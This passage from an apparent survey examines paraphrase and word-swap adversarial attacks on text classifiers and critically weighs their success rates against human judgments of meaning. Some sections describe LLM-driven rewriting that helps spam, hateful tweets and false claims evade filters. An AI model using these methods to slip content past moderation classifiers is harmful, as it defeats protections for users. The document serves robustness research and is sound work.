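This loss doesn't measure meaning. A one-word change gets the best possible distance score even if that word reverses the sentence, and a simpler version of the attack drops the distance term. Some of the published examples are sound, such as a request to "call a cab" that became a request to "find a taxi", but others clearly aren't. "Flat, misguided comedy" became "witty and misguide good comedy", which a classifier would be right to call positive, and "a rehash of every gangster movie" became "a rehash of every good film".

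On the SST-2 film reviews, the version with the distance term lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 94% to 53%. Crowd workers labelled a sample of rewritten reviews, and their majority label matched the original for about 70% of DILMA's. At face value, that figure means changed labels could explain up to 30 of the 41 points of accuracy that the classifier lost.

But the same workers matched the original label for only 72% of the texts from HotFlip, a mild attack that cut RoBERTa's accuracy by just two points. Much of the disagreement may therefore have come from the workers or the dataset, but the study gives no figure for unaltered reviews to check this against.

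### Following the gradient

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) adapted the method behind the panda example to text in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*. Their attack, GBDA, temporarily uses mixtures of words because there is nothing halfway between two words.

At each position in the text, GBDA keeps a score for each word-piece in the vocabulary and converts the scores into shares. If "worry" has a share of 0.7 and "hell" 0.3, the classifier receives a vector that is 70% "worry" and 30% "hell". The shares can change gradually, so the attack can follow the gradient. GBDA also adds random noise to the scores and makes one word dominate each mixture, since the final text has to consist of real words.

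The attack adjusts the scores to minimise:

loss = M + λ₁ · F + λ₂ · (1 − BERTScore)

M is positive until the classifier scores a wrong label above the correct one by a chosen margin. F is the negative log-probability of the text under a left-to-right language model, so it penalises improbable wording. After 100 rounds of adjustment, GBDA draws up to 100 actual texts and stops at the first one the classifier mislabels.

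GBDA penalises low similarity and fluency, but it has no final filter to reject a text that scores badly on them. One AG News story originally reports that Turkey is a step closer to Brussels and that the European Commission will approve accession talks. GBDA altered it once with the fluency term and once without, and the classifier labelled both versions Business instead of World. The version with the fluency term is more readable but factually wrong, since the "European Commission" becomes the "eurozone Union" and the talks are with Barcelona. In the version without it, Turkey is a step closer to "Uber Thecom Commission".

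GBDA reduced BERT's accuracy on AG News from 95.1% to 3.5%, and on IMDB from 93.0% to 1.8%. The average cosine similarity between the original and rewritten texts under the Universal Sentence Encoder was 0.80 on AG News and 0.96 on IMDB, where the texts are much longer.

The published entailment examples suggest that some of these successes are spurious. In two of the three that Guo and colleagues show, the attack removed a negation. In one, it changed "There is no assigned value" for the maximum concentration of a pesticide to "There is varying assigned value", and the classifier stopped labeling the sentence a contradiction of the premise. That change was correct, because the contradiction depended on the word "no".

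GBDA is a white-box attack, but the texts it produces can also fool other models. Guo and colleagues ran the search against GPT-2, then tried the resulting texts on BERT, using only BERT's labels. This cut BERT's accuracy on AG News to 8.8% with an average of 107 queries per text, compared with 12.6% and 357 queries for TextFooler.

In one test, people saw an unaltered Yelp text and an altered one and had ten seconds to pick the altered one. They were right 76% of the time for GBDA and 78% for BAE, where guessing would give 50%. They didn't judge whether the altered text kept the original meaning or label.

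GBDA optimises the whole text at once, but it can only replace word-pieces one for one, not insert or delete them. Its output is therefore closer to a set of word swaps than to SCPN's restructured sentences.

### Rewarding a paraphraser

A paraphrasing model can restructure sentences freely, and training can teach it which paraphrases fool a classifier. Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2022), in *A Multi-Faceted Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, did this with reinforcement learning. The model writes a paraphrase, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to write similar paraphrases if the reward was high. In the 2024 successor, *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, the reward is based on how far the classifier's confidence in the correct label falls, and it is zero unless the paraphrase meets five conditions:

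- An entailment model gives a probability below 0.2 that the paraphrase contradicts the original.
- The cosine similarity of the two sentence vectors is at least 0.8.
- An acceptability model gives the paraphrase a probability of at least 0.5 of being a well-formed sentence.
- The lengths differ by no more than 30 characters.
- The paraphrase doesn't add a contrasting word such as "however" at the start or end.

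The training penalises the model for producing sentences that the original paraphraser would rarely have written. It also gives no reward for a paraphrase with a similarity of 0.79, even if that paraphrase cuts the classifier's confidence from 0.95 to 0.40. GBDA, by contrast, can accept lower similarity in exchange for a larger effect on the classifier.

The researchers added the last two conditions after seeing what the model did without them. Given a review saying that a film "fails to hit the entertainment bull's-eye", it learned to add "nonetheless" at the end or to cut the review down to the film's title. Other rewrites added a phone number, repeated "and" up to the maximum length, or changed "fails to hit" to "fails to fail to hit".

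After training, the model generates 48 paraphrases of each text. The attack succeeds if the classifier mislabels at least one paraphrase that meets the conditions. The table compares this attack with others under the same conditions, on short film reviews and sentences from financial news.

| Attack | Film reviews | Queries per review | Financial news | Queries per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
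| Paraphraser before training | 14.5% | 48 | 11.3% | 48 |
| Paraphraser after training | 85.5% | 48 | 88.1% | 48 |
| TextFooler | 67.7% | 52 | 50.9% | 72 |
| Strongest word-level attack | 93.9% | 976 | 91.2% | 1,331 |

The trained model nearly matched the strongest word-level attack using about a twentieth as many queries. That figure excludes the queries made during training, so the method saves queries overall only for someone attacking many texts.

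A small human check on the financial news was less favourable. The correct label stayed the same in 59% of the trained model's adversarial examples, 50% of those from the strongest word-level attack, and all of those from the untrained paraphraser. Training had led the model to change the correct label along with the classifier's answer, even though every example had met the five conditions.

In one published example, a sentence reporting that net sales "decreased" to EUR 49.8 million was paraphrased to say that they "were limited to" that figure, and the classifier's prediction changed from negative to neutral. "Limited" is milder than "decreased" but doesn't contradict it, which gives the entailment check no grounds for rejecting the paraphrase. When neutral is one of the labels, softening a sentence may be enough to change its correct label.

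Training still helped after allowing for this. If 59% of the successes on financial news are real, the success rate falls from 88.1% to about 52%. The untrained paraphraser reached at most 21.4% across four ways of generating candidates. The trained model also found about 28 apparent successes per sentence, so an attacker who read them could often pick one that had kept its label.

### Searching by class probabilities

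Moraffah and Liu also search a latent space, but they use the classifier's probabilities to decide where to look next. Their generator is a variational autoencoder, in which a BERT-based network encodes a sentence as a list of numbers and a GPT-2-based network decodes the numbers into a sentence. They fine-tune it on the classifier's training texts to keep its output fluent.

The search looks for a shift μ that tends to produce misclassified sentences when added to the original's numbers. In each round it tries 20 random shifts δ around μ, decodes each into a sentence, and queries the classifier. The loss for each sentence combines the classifier's preference for the correct label with a penalty for low BERTScore. With the spread of the random shifts fixed at 1, the update is:

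μ ← μ − η · average of [ loss × (δ − μ) ]

Suppose μ is 0, and the search finds a loss of 0.5 for a shift of +1 and a loss of 1.5 for a shift of −1. The average of loss times shift is (0.5 − 1.5) / 2 = −0.5, so μ increases by 0.5η, towards the shift with the lower loss. The search needs no gradients from the classifier, but 50 rounds of 20 sentences take 1,000 queries.

In one example, a Yelp review calls a drink "the best cappuccino I've had since Italy". The attack changed this to "the finest I've had since Italy" and made similar changes to the rest of the review. BERT's label for the review then changed from positive to negative.

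The experiments also separate the effect of the generator from that of the feedback. These are success rates against BERT on AG News:

| Generator | No feedback | Labels only | Choosing the candidate with the lowest score for the correct label | Full search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing model | 63.4% | 68.1% | 75.2% | not possible |
| GAN | 62.9% | 70.2% | 73.1% | not possible |
| Variational autoencoder | 69.1% | 75.4% | 77.3% | 81.2% |

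More feedback helped every generator, but the unguided results in the first column are the most surprising. BERT normally labels more than nine in ten AG News stories correctly, yet it apparently got most of these rewrites wrong. Either BERT is extremely sensitive to rewording, or many of the rewrites no longer told the same story. The average cosine similarity under the Universal Sentence Encoder was only 0.58 for the unguided paraphrases and 0.72 for the full search. No human judges checked the results, so we can't tell from this experiment how much each explanation contributes.

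The effect of the similarity penalty is also unclear. Moraffah and Liu say they left it out of this comparison, but the full search has exactly the same success rate and similarity here as in their main results, which are supposed to include the penalty.

### Large language models as rewriters and targets

A large language model can paraphrase a text without special training, but a general request for a rewrite may not fool another such model. *From Insight to Exploit* tested PromptAttack, an earlier method that uses fixed instructions to have a language model add typos, swap synonyms or paraphrase. PromptAttack succeeded on at most 1.2% of texts in any dataset against GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B.

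The paper's own attack, Dynamic Deceptor, gives the rewriter feedback. One language model explains why the target gave its answer, plans a change, writes the new text, and scores its similarity to the original from 1 to 10. If the target still gives the right label or the similarity is too low, the process repeats with that result as feedback, for up to eight rounds. The attacker needs to see only the target's label. With GPT-4o, the attack cost about seven cents per text.

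The researchers used 300 texts from one spam dataset and 100 from each of the other four. All the texts were from the class that a filter should catch, and the attack was meant to make the target classifier miss them. Similarity figures are available for four of the five datasets, and those below are for rewrites by GPT-4o.

| Dataset | Success, Llama-3-70B | Success, GPT-4o | BERTScore | Encoder cosine | GPT-4o's own score |
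|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 63.5% | 51.5% | 0.85 | 0.50 | 7.7 |
| Hateful or offensive tweets | 98.9% | 96.8% | 0.89 | 0.52 | 8.6 |
| Toxic comments | 86.0% | 75.0% | 0.86 | 0.46 | 7.6 |
| False political claims | 100% | 65.5% | 0.88 | 0.65 | 8.3 |
| General spam | 61.3% | 47.4% | – | – | – |

The three similarity measures give very different impressions. An average cosine of about 0.5 would fail almost any threshold in the earlier literature, while GPT-4o's scores suggest close paraphrases. The researchers trust GPT-4o, and as evidence they give two sentences that call a project "a complete success" and "a complete failure". BERTScore gave the pair 0.96 and the encoder gave it 0.82, but GPT-4o gave it 1 out of 10.

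GPT-4o clearly did better on that pair, but judging a paraphrase takes more than recognising opposites. In another example, a spam message asks people to phone about an important customer service announcement. The rewrite is about changes to the billing of a subscription that began on 1 February, none of which is in the original. The encoder gave this pair a cosine similarity of only 0.29, but the attack accepted it. The researchers defend the rewrite because it still gets people to call the number. It might well serve a spammer's purpose, but it isn't a paraphrase of the original message.

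Llama-3-70B was a worse judge. It gave pairs either 1 to 2 or at least 6, so the researchers set its threshold at 6, compared with 7 for GPT-4o. Its rewrites of offensive tweets had an average cosine similarity of 0.10 from the encoder, yet it scored them 7.7 out of 10. In a simpler version of the attack, where the rewriter plans its own changes, many of Llama's spam rewrites were short fragments of the original that still received high scores.

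The new labels for some of the most successful rewrites were probably correct. One original tweet rates someone from 1 to 10 and refers to them with an insult, which the rewrite replaces with "this person". Many readers would no longer call the tweet hateful or offensive. Another rewrite changed a false claim that a congressman "is responsible for" a loan guarantee to say that he "supported" it, which means something different and might be true. The researchers acknowledge that their rewrites of abusive posts were often less aggressive and that some rewrites of fake news added fictional details. They did not run a human study to measure how often this happened.

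The researchers also gave the successful tweet rewrites to an older hate-speech classifier, which flagged none of them. They interpret this as evidence that the attack transfers well between models, but any competent classifier would give the same result if the attack had simply removed the hateful content.

### Evidence from Bangla and from newer classifiers

Most of this work is on English, but *destroR* (Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues, 2025) tested Bangla sentiment classifiers on rewrites produced by a paraphrasing model and by back-translation through English. Each rewrite had to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the original under LaBSE, a multilingual encoder. In one case, back-translation turned a comment meaning roughly "in a word, extraordinary" into "it's unbelievable", and the classifier's prediction changed from positive to neutral.

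Against an ordinary fine-tuned BanglaBERT, paraphrasing changed about 13% of the correct answers and back-translation changed 14% to 18%. These rates are far below those of the guided attacks, as expected, because each text was rewritten only once and without using the classifier.

The main experiment tested attacks on five models that had already been trained on adversarial examples. Paraphrasing succeeded 15.3% of the time and back-translation 21.5%, compared with 32.1% for TextFooler and 54.2% for BAE. Ahmed and colleagues say the word-level attacks did better because they are free to search for changes that flip the label, while the paraphrasers have to write a fluent sentence with the same meaning. BAE's lead may also be partly spurious, because its word swaps did badly with human readers in English. No one checked the Bangla rewrites systematically, and the researchers note that LaBSE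 can overestimate similarity for very short texts.

The success of paraphrasing also depended on the classifier. It fooled MuRIL, a model trained on many Indian languages, 9.2% of the time and BanglishBERT, a model built for Bangla, 18.9% of the time.

There is much less evidence on the classifiers of late 2026. GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B date from 2024, and newer models may be both harder to fool and better at writing rewrites. Some recent work still focuses on swapping words. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) used a genetic algorithm to choose replacements, reducing one classifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%. The search doesn't change the sentence structure or set a minimum similarity, so the result is of little use for judging paraphrase attacks. *JevAdvBench* reports that the newer model Jev resists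 synonym swaps, but this doesn't show how Jev would handle a rewrite of the whole sentence.

The table compares the generators by the access they need and the limits they place on a rewrite. For generators that don't use the classifier while writing, it omits the access to labels needed to check finished rewrites.

| Generator | Access needed | How meaning is constrained | How form is constrained | Did people check? |
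|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCPN | None while writing | Learned from paraphrases; sentence similarity of at least 0.7; word overlap | Grammatical template | Yes, quality and labels |
| Back-translation (Iyyer and colleagues) | None while writing | Quality of the translation | Quality of the translation | Yes, quality and labels |
| GAN search | Labels | Small shifts in latent space | The generator's training | Not in Moraffah and Liu's tests |
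| DILMA | Labelled data for a stand-in classifier | Number of changed words only | Masked language model | Yes, labels |
| GBDA | Gradients, or labels when transferring from another model | BERTScore penalty | Language-model penalty | Only whether the text looked altered |
| Rewarded paraphraser | Confidence scores | No contradiction; sentence similarity of at least 0.8 | Acceptability model; similar length | Yes, labels in a small sample |
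| Autoencoder search | Class probabilities and training texts | BERTScore penalty | Fine-tuned GPT-2 decoder | No |
| Dynamic Deceptor | Labels | Language model's score of at least 6 or 7 out of 10 | The language model's own fluency | No formal study |
| Bangla paraphrase and back-translation | None while writing | LaBSE similarity of at least 0.7 | Paraphrasing and translation models | No formal study |

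## What human readers make of the rewrites

Several of these generators, including RewritingSampler, come without any check by human readers. Xu and colleagues report no human ratings in their 2020 paper, but they print 18 of the sampler's successful rewrites, 11 of news items and seven of film reviews. These examples give some idea of the kinds of rewrites counted in its success rates.

### A close reading of 18 rewrites

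Xu and colleagues describe three of the news rewrites as coherent and similar in meaning to their originals. In one, however, the Eagles' 34-to-31 win becomes a "21-to-22 victory", an impossible score for a winning side. In another, a dispute over Canadian cattle exports to the United States becomes a dispute over British beef and the whole world.

The table sorts all 18 examples by how the rewrite affected the meaning and the correct label. Another reader might classify a few of them differently, and published examples are rarely a random sample.

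| Result of the rewrite | News items | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Sound paraphrase | 1 | 1 |
| Label kept, but facts or meaning changed | 6 | 2 |
| Label arguably changed | 4 | 4 |

The headline about Turkey is the sound news paraphrase, if we overlook the added word "full". In the sound film review paraphrase, the original praises "a well-done film of a self-reflexive, philosophical nature". The sampler changed "well-done" to "well-made" and the comma to "but", which changed the classifier's answer from positive to negative. A reader would still call this praise. Because so little else changed, the example also shows that the classifier erred because its answer depends on details of wording unrelated to the reviewer's opinion.

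The classifier also makes real errors on the rewrites that changed the facts, such as labelling the Eagles report as World. But these errors are weaker evidence that rewording causes misclassification, because each rewrite is in effect a new story. In one rewrite, fines on three Czech phone companies change from a total of $1.7 million to an average of $3.2 billion, and the offence changes from breaking competition rules to breaking banking rules. The classifier gets about 8% of ordinary AG News stories wrong, so a sampler that generates up to 100 new stories for each original would find some mistakes even if the classifier labelled every true paraphrase correctly.

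In one of these examples, the original story is about IT managers' attitudes to security, under the headline "Viruses keep on growing". The sampler left the body almost untouched but changed the headline to "Guaranteed investing?". The classifier then changed the story's label from Science/Technology to Business, apparently because the two-word headline outweighed the rest of the text.

When a rewrite has arguably changed the correct label, a change in the classifier's answer isn't evidence of an error. In one rewrite, Colgate-Palmolive, a toothpaste maker in the original, becomes a "software maker" that is cutting jobs, and the classifier changes its answer from Business to Science/Technology. A person who knew nothing else about the company might do the same. One negative review complains that intelligent viewers won't accept what the film wants them to believe. Its rewrite begins "this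 rather intelligent movie", which compliments the film instead of the viewers. Another reviewer is disappointed that a mystery "becomes simply a monster chase film". In the rewrite, it "becomes quite a monster chase film", which sounds like a recommendation.

The original label can be doubtful too. The dataset labels a story headlined "Gates and Ballmer get pay raises" as Science/Technology. The rewrite changes their pay to dividends, and the classifier labels it Business, which would have been a reasonable label for the original.

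Much of the damage is to scores, dates, sums of money and job titles, which the sampler changes freely. It generally keeps names, such as the Cleveland Browns and a minister called Andy Mitchell. A sum of word vectors probably does little to prevent these changes, since different numbers tend to appear in much the same contexts.

### Asking whether the meaning survived

One person's reading of 18 examples can't give a reliable rate. For each combination of attack and dataset, Morris and colleagues had ten crowd workers rate each of 100 successful examples. The workers saw the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated their agreement that the changes preserved the original meaning on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

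The researchers proposed an average of 4, or "agree", as the minimum for a valid example. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. In one of TextFooler's rewrites, a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". On average, only about five of the ten workers chose the most common answer, so the averages are more trustworthy than the score of any one example.

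People's judgments of a rewrite depend on how the question is worded. Morris and colleagues recruited their workers on Mechanical Turk, a website that offers a ready-made form asking how similar two sentences are. They avoided the form because people tend to call two sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ. The sentences about the romantic ride and the sappy motorbike are otherwise identical, so it is fair to call them similar. Asking whether the changes preserved the meaning makes people focus on the few words that differ. A study that asks only about similarity will therefore tend to favour attacks that change few words, regardless of how those changes affect the sentence.

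The results also depend on which answers readers can choose. In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu and colleagues at IBM let readers answer "cannot tell" when asked about a review's sentiment. For TextFooler's stronger attack on short Yelp reviews, 69% of answers matched the original sentiment, 21% were the opposite and 10% were "cannot tell". For unaltered reviews, the figures were 86%, 6% and 7%. Without the "cannot tell" option, undecided readers would have had to guess, and some of their guesses would have counted as preserved labels.

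Morris and colleagues next looked for limits that would satisfy readers. They showed workers pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other generally preserves a sentence's meaning. They used the answers to raise the minimum cosine similarity between swapped words from 0.5 to 0.9. With that limit in place, they generated examples at sentence-similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99, had workers rate them, and chose 0.98. They also required that LanguageTool, the grammar checker, find no new errors. The table compares TextFooler with this adjusted version.

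| Dataset | Meaning rating, original | Meaning rating, adjusted | Success, original | Success, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| SNLI | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Strict limits also reject good rewrites, so the 10.6% figure for MR understates how many reviews have a valid adversarial example. Morris and colleagues print ten attacks chosen at random, and in eight of them TextFooler succeeded but the adjusted version failed. Some of the eight were rightly rejected, such as one that changed "beautifully articulated portrayals" to "terribly jointed portrayals". But another only changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which most readers would surely accept. The true rate for synonym swaps therefore lies between the two columns.

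The 0.98 threshold is also specific to this experiment. It applies to a version of BERT tuned to measure similarity, and the workers saw only texts that had already passed the strict limit on individual words. That limit can't apply to whole-sentence rewrites, so the experiment doesn't show what sentence similarity score those rewrites would need.

Later work has often continued to rely on the computed score. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023) presents BODEGA, a framework for attacking classifiers that detect misinformation. It assumes that a text very similar to the original keeps the same label, because without this assumption people would have to relabel every example. A 2024 competition used an extended version of BODEGA. According to one team's report, *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024), manual checking found that only 11% of the adversarial examples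 preserved the meaning, far fewer than the automatic scores suggested.

### Nine attacks and 378 readers

The largest of these reader studies, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), recruited 378 adults to judge more than 3,000 texts and asked them directly about the label. Some texts were original and some were altered by nine word-level attacks. All came from film and business reviews and had at most 50 words.

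Each participant first read five altered texts and five originals, one at a time, and said whether each was positive or negative and whether a computer had altered it. Later they saw other altered texts next to the originals and judged whether the changes added grammatical errors and whether they preserved the meaning. In the table, FGA and IGA are variants of GeneticAttack, and PSO is an attack that searches for the best combination of swaps.

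| Attack | Given the correct label | Suspected of alteration | New grammatical errors | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 29.0% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 16.4% | 1.70 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 39.1% | 1.99 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 55.4% | 2.07 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 48.0% | 2.09 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 34.5% | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 50.5% | 2.47 |
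| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 43.9% | 2.09 |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 47.0% | 2.58 |
| All nine | 71.86% | 60.33% | 40.6% | 2.11 |
| Unaltered texts | 88.78% | 21.43% | – | – |

Participants disagreed with the dataset's labels on 11% of the unaltered texts, so the attack did not cause every mismatch on an altered text. If they misjudged the altered texts equally often, then about 22% of all altered texts, and about 43% of those from BAE and CLARE, had really changed sentiment. These shares would be lower if some altered texts were so garbled that participants had to guess.

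BAE and CLARE take their replacement words from a masked language model, which readily produces antonyms. The attacks favour the candidates that most reduce the score for the correct label. In "the acting is superb", they may well replace "superb" with "awful", which keeps the sentence grammatical but reverses the opinion.

The other columns fit this explanation. CLARE added the fewest grammatical errors of the nine attacks, and both BAE and CLARE were among the three that aroused the least suspicion. But they tied for the lowest score on preserving meaning. TextFooler, FGA and IGA choose replacements from counter-fitted vectors, which exclude most antonyms. Their rewrites usually kept the label, although readers found more grammatical errors in them.

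Changing more words made readers more suspicious but had no measurable effect on whether they gave the correct label. This may be because one well-chosen word can reverse the meaning of a short review.

The suspicion rates probably overstate what an ordinary reader would notice. Participants read at the start of the questionnaire that a program might have replaced some of the words, and half of the texts in the first part were altered. After this warning, they suspected more than a fifth of the genuine texts. Morris and colleagues found similar results in a test on MR, where workers flagged 57% of TextFooler's rewrites and about 19% of the originals.

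Automatic grammar checking missed much of what the readers objected to. LanguageTool found errors in 17.7% of the altered texts, while readers judged that 40.6% contained errors the originals didn't have. Some of the difference may come from awkward word choices that readers count as bad grammar but that break none of the software's rules.

Dyrmishi and colleagues also report that participants were less suspicious of texts in which they saw grammatical errors, and conclude that grammar has little to do with whether a text seems natural. The researchers may have misread the answers. Participants who read a text on its own were asked whether it respected the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant that it had no errors. If the researchers counted "yes" as reporting an error, participants were actually more suspicious of ungrammatical texts, as one would expect. The same mistake would explain why CLARE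 seems to have the most errors when people read its texts alone and the fewest when they compare them with the originals. The 40.6% isn't affected, because it comes from a different question, in which "yes" did mean that there were new errors.

### People as attackers

Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, had 43 crowd workers try to fool a sentiment classifier by editing 170 IMDB reviews. The workers could replace single words but not add or delete any, and they saw the classifier's new prediction after every change. They succeeded on 86% of reviews when they were free to change the meaning, but on only 48.8% when they had to preserve the meaning and grammar.

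Other people then rated the sentiment of the results. The last column gives the average number of queries for successful examples that kept their sentiment.

| Attacker | Success | Successes that kept the sentiment | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 11 |
| GeneticAttack (faster variant) | 38.2% | 86% | 3,558 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 515 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 293 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 140,956 |

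The workers reversed the sentiment far more often than the algorithms did, despite instructions not to. This may be partly because the interface coloured each word according to its influence on the prediction, and the most influential words in a sentiment classifier tend to be the ones that express an opinion. The workers' changes read about as naturally as the algorithms' and added grammatical errors less often than TextFooler's.

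Mozes and colleagues emphasise how few queries people needed, but the figure of 11 leaves out the queries used to colour the words. Colouring takes one query per word, or about 200 for a typical IMDB review. People still used far fewer queries than most of the algorithms, but the comparison with BAE is closer than it looks.

BAE kept the sentiment of 82% of these reviews, whereas Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants gave the correct label to only 55.4% of its rewrites. Text length probably explains most of the gap, because a one-sentence review has no other sentences to show its sentiment when a key word changes. In one longer IMDB review, TextFooler changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies", and readers still gave the review the most negative rating possible, presumably because the rest of it was clearly negative.

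A rewrite may change the meaning of a text even if the label still fits. Herel and colleagues had readers judge whether TextFooler's rewrites of Yelp reviews kept their meaning, and the readers rejected most of them.

### Readers and whole-sentence rewrites

The studies by Morris, Dyrmishi, Mozes and their colleagues all had people judge word swaps in reviews. Mozes and colleagues suspected that swapping words is too restrictive even for people, and proposed letting them rephrase whole passages. No study of whole-sentence attacks on ordinary topic or sentiment classifiers seems to match the scale of Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey. The evidence consists of small checks that developers ran on their own attacks, a few larger studies with other aims, and one experiment from 2026 that comes close to what Mozes and colleagues proposed. The ratings reported for Rewrite and Rollback add little because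 its edits are mostly small.

The check in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* is typical of the small ones. Three of the paper's co-authors judged rewrites of 41 sentences of financial news, without knowing which method had produced each one. The untrained paraphraser got a perfect score for keeping labels, but it had fooled the classifier on only 18 of the 41 sentences, probably the easiest to attack. The trained model scored 59%. The version they rated, which was not the best one, had fooled the classifier on about 80% of sentences, so it did so while keeping the label on only about 47%.

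*Adversarial GLUE* (2021) is a benchmark built from both word-level and sentence-level attacks. Five people labelled each example, and the researchers kept it only if at least four agreed and the majority chose the original label. On film reviews, this filter removed 60% of the examples from one sentence-level attack and between 87% and 91% from each of the seven others, which included both kinds. A later paper, *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024), summarises the result as around 90% of examples either changing the meaning or dividing the annotators. The share with a changed label must be smaller, because disagreement alone was enough to remove an example, but rewriting whole sentences did not reliably prevent removal.

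Two recent studies looked at paraphrase attacks on systems other than text classifiers. *SPARTA* (2025) paraphrases requests to a program that marks the part of an image described in the request. The researchers checked 310 pairs by hand and found that their automatic paraphrase detector, a language model that scored each pair up to 5, accepted too many bad paraphrases. Most of its mistakes had the top score, so raising the threshold would not have removed them. *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) rewrites scientific abstracts so that a language model reviews them more favourably. Human judges found that its abstracts kept their meaning and read naturally about as often as ordinary paraphrases did.

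The most informative experiment is in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026). People and Llama 3.3, a large language model, attacked a classifier that distinguishes true personal stories from invented ones with 78% accuracy. Each attacker started with a story that the classifier had labelled correctly with at least 80% confidence, and had up to ten attempts to rewrite it so that the label changed. They had to keep the meaning and stay within 20 words of the original length, and they saw the classifier's label and confidence after each attempt.

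A separate group of 349 people read a three-sentence summary of the original story and rated how realistically a given version followed from it. Llama's rewrites scored as well as the originals, but the human rewrites scored lower. The researchers therefore discarded the 70 lowest-rated human rewrites, almost a quarter of the total, but kept all of Llama's.

| Task | People succeeded | Llama 3.3 succeeded |
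|---|---|---|
| Make an invented story pass as true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Make a true story pass as invented | 52.2% | 4.2% |

Llama's rewrites made stories look true to the classifier, whether Llama was meant to make them look true or invented. The researchers also had Llama paraphrase each story once, with no mention of deception. The classifier had been unusually confident that the invented stories were invented, but it labelled 35.4% of them as true after this paraphrase, compared with 53.8% after Llama's first deliberate attempt. Some of the change may come from choosing only stories on which the classifier was so confident, since any rewording would tend to lower its confidence.

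These errors are easier to accept as real than most in sentiment classification. Whether a story is invented depends on where it came from, so rewording it can't make it true, and no word swap reverses the label the way changing "good" to "bad" can in a review. The drawback is that readers can't confirm the label from the text, because it doesn't show whether the events happened.

The check on meaning was also lenient, because a rewrite can follow realistically from a three-sentence summary while adding or dropping any detail that the summary omits. One original describes picking up a niece at about 9 a.m. and forgetting about diets over waffles. A human attacker kept both details, but Llama dropped them and added a line about creating "lasting memories", which the summary would be unlikely to rule out. If the raters had compared each rewrite with the full original, as Morris and colleagues'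 workers did, Pfründer and colleagues might have had to discard some of Llama's rewrites too.

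## Defending a classifier against rewritten input

The usual defence against rewritten text is adversarial training. The developer attacks the classifier with rewrites of its training texts, gives each successful rewrite the label of its original, and trains the classifier further on the rewrites and originals together. This corrects a mistake if the original's label is still right for the rewrite, but otherwise it trains the classifier to make a new one. For example, the sampled rewrite that began "the avengers is a bad movie" would enter the training data as a positive review.

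### Training on adversarial examples

Xu and Veeramachaneni tried this with their 2021 sampler, the forerunner of R&R. They trained BERT classifiers on ordinary texts mixed with examples from a single attack, then attacked the trained classifiers with several methods. The table gives accuracy after each attack, with the change due to the training in brackets.

| Attack | AG News, trained on TextFooler | AG News, trained on sampler | MR, trained on TextFooler | MR, trained on sampler |
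|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9 (−0.3) | 91.4 (−0.8) | 86.6 (−1.5) | 82.8 (−5.3) |
| TextFooler | 53.0 (+40.5) | 14.5 (+2.0) | 28.8 (+19.3) | 2.9 (−6.6) |
| BERT-Attack | 28.9 (+10.5) | 18.2 (−0.2) | 12.7 (−1.2) | 9.6 (−4.3) |
| BAE | 79.4 (+5.8) | 74.3 (+0.7) | 43.4 (+5.9) | 30.8 (−6.7) |
| Sampler | 19.2 (+4.8) | 58.0 (+43.6) | 1.0 (+0.4) | 17.2 (+16.6) |

They concluded that only training on the sampler's own examples protects a classifier from the sampler. The figures support this, but such training also gave little protection against other attacks. It did almost nothing against TextFooler on AG News, and on MR it left the classifier weaker against every other attack. The classifiers seem to have learned the patterns of one attack rather than a general tolerance of rewording.

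Training on the sampler also lowered ordinary accuracy on MR by 5.3 points, and mislabelled examples are a likely cause. Crowd workers agreed with the dataset's label on 93.3% of unaltered MR reviews but only 71.3% of the sampler's rewrites. If they misread both kinds equally often, about a quarter of the rewrites had changed sentiment. On AG News, agreement was 80.0% for both unaltered and rewritten text, and training lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points.

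However, TextFooler's MR rewrites were nearly as bad, with 73.5% agreement, and training on them caused a drop of only 1.5 points. Fluency may explain the difference, though the experiment doesn't test this. TextFooler roughly tripled the perplexity of the reviews, so a classifier could learn to treat its odd wording as a special case. A fluent rewrite with the wrong label looks like a real review from the opposite class.

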